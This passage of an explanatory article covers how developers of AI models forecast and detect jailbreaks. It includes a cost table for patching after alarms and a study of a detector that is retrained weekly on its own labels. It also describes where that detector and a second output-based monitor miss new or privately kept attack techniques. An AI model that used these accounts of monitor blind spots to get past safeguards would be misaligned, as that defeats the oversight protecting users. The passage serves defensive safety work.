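If a patch costs one unit and would prevent a loss of ten, the developer should act whenever the probability is above 10%. The probability is 27% after an alarm and 2% without one, so the developer should patch only after an alarm. Without the test, the developer would have only the average probability of 8% and would patch nothing.

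The next table gives the total cost for all 131 families, counting both patches and losses, when each patch costs one unit.

| Loss from each large family | Patch nothing | Patch everything | Patch after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 131 | 37 |
| 10 | 110 | 131 | 55 |
| 20 | 220 | 131 | 77 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 131 | 253 |

The test helps in the middle two rows, where it cuts the cost by about 50% and 40%, respectively. If the loss is very small, the developer should ignore the alarms and patch nothing. If it is very large, the developer should patch everything, since even a 2% risk is too high. In this example, the test is useful only when the loss is about 4 to 45 times the cost of a patch.

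For a dangerous jailbreak, the last row is probably the most realistic. If a technique helped people build weapons, a developer wouldn't wait to see whether it became popular. Forecasts are more useful for the many techniques that do moderate harm, when staff don't have time to deal with all of them.

The calculation also assumes that the patch comes early enough to prevent the whole loss. Waiting for more evidence raises *p* but lowers *L*. If jailbreaks followed the same pattern as the Facebook photos, a technique with five users would have a 5% chance of reaching 100, and one with 50 users would have a 50% chance. But by then half of those 100 people would already be using it. A developer who can patch quickly can wait longer for a better forecast.

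### Detection without a forecast

A developer can also skip the forecast and train a detector to recognise jailbreaks as people use them, but the detector may go out of date. When Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of prompts from 2023 and didn't update it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then tried retraining the detector every week. Paying people to label all the new prompts would be too expensive, so they treated the detector's own labels from the past week as correct. With the detector set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, and using human labels instead did no better.

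This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Last week's detector could still recognise most of this week's jailbreaks, and training on those prepared it for the slightly different ones that came next. It also needed enough human labels at the start. With only a week of them instead of a month, the self-trained version could no longer keep mistaken flags down to 0.1%.

The rarity of jailbreaks leads to false alarms here too. Suppose that one in 1,000 prompts is a jailbreak. Out of a million prompts, the detector would catch 997 of the 1,000 jailbreaks but also flag 999 harmless prompts. About half of its flags would be correct, which is still much better than 27%, and the detector doesn't have to predict anybody's behaviour.

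The results may be too optimistic for current use. About 3,000 of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks in the data were simulated draws from 76 prompts. A popular prompt could therefore keep appearing for weeks, which gave the detector time to learn it. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

The detector was much worse at catching entirely new kinds of jailbreak. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attack methods that it hadn't seen in training. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% for one method and 14% for the other. A separate monitor, which looks for harmful answers and then checks whether the same wording gets the model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. It was less accurate than the detector on familiar jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human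 analysts.

This kind of monitoring is more likely to catch a technique that many people use. If the monitor has a 51% chance of catching each harmful use of a new technique, and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of the first five. The errors probably aren't independent, since a technique that gets past the monitor once may well do so again. Even so, the developer has thousands of chances to notice a technique that spreads to thousands of people. The monitor may miss a technique that a few people keep to themselves, and so may any forecast based on public posts.
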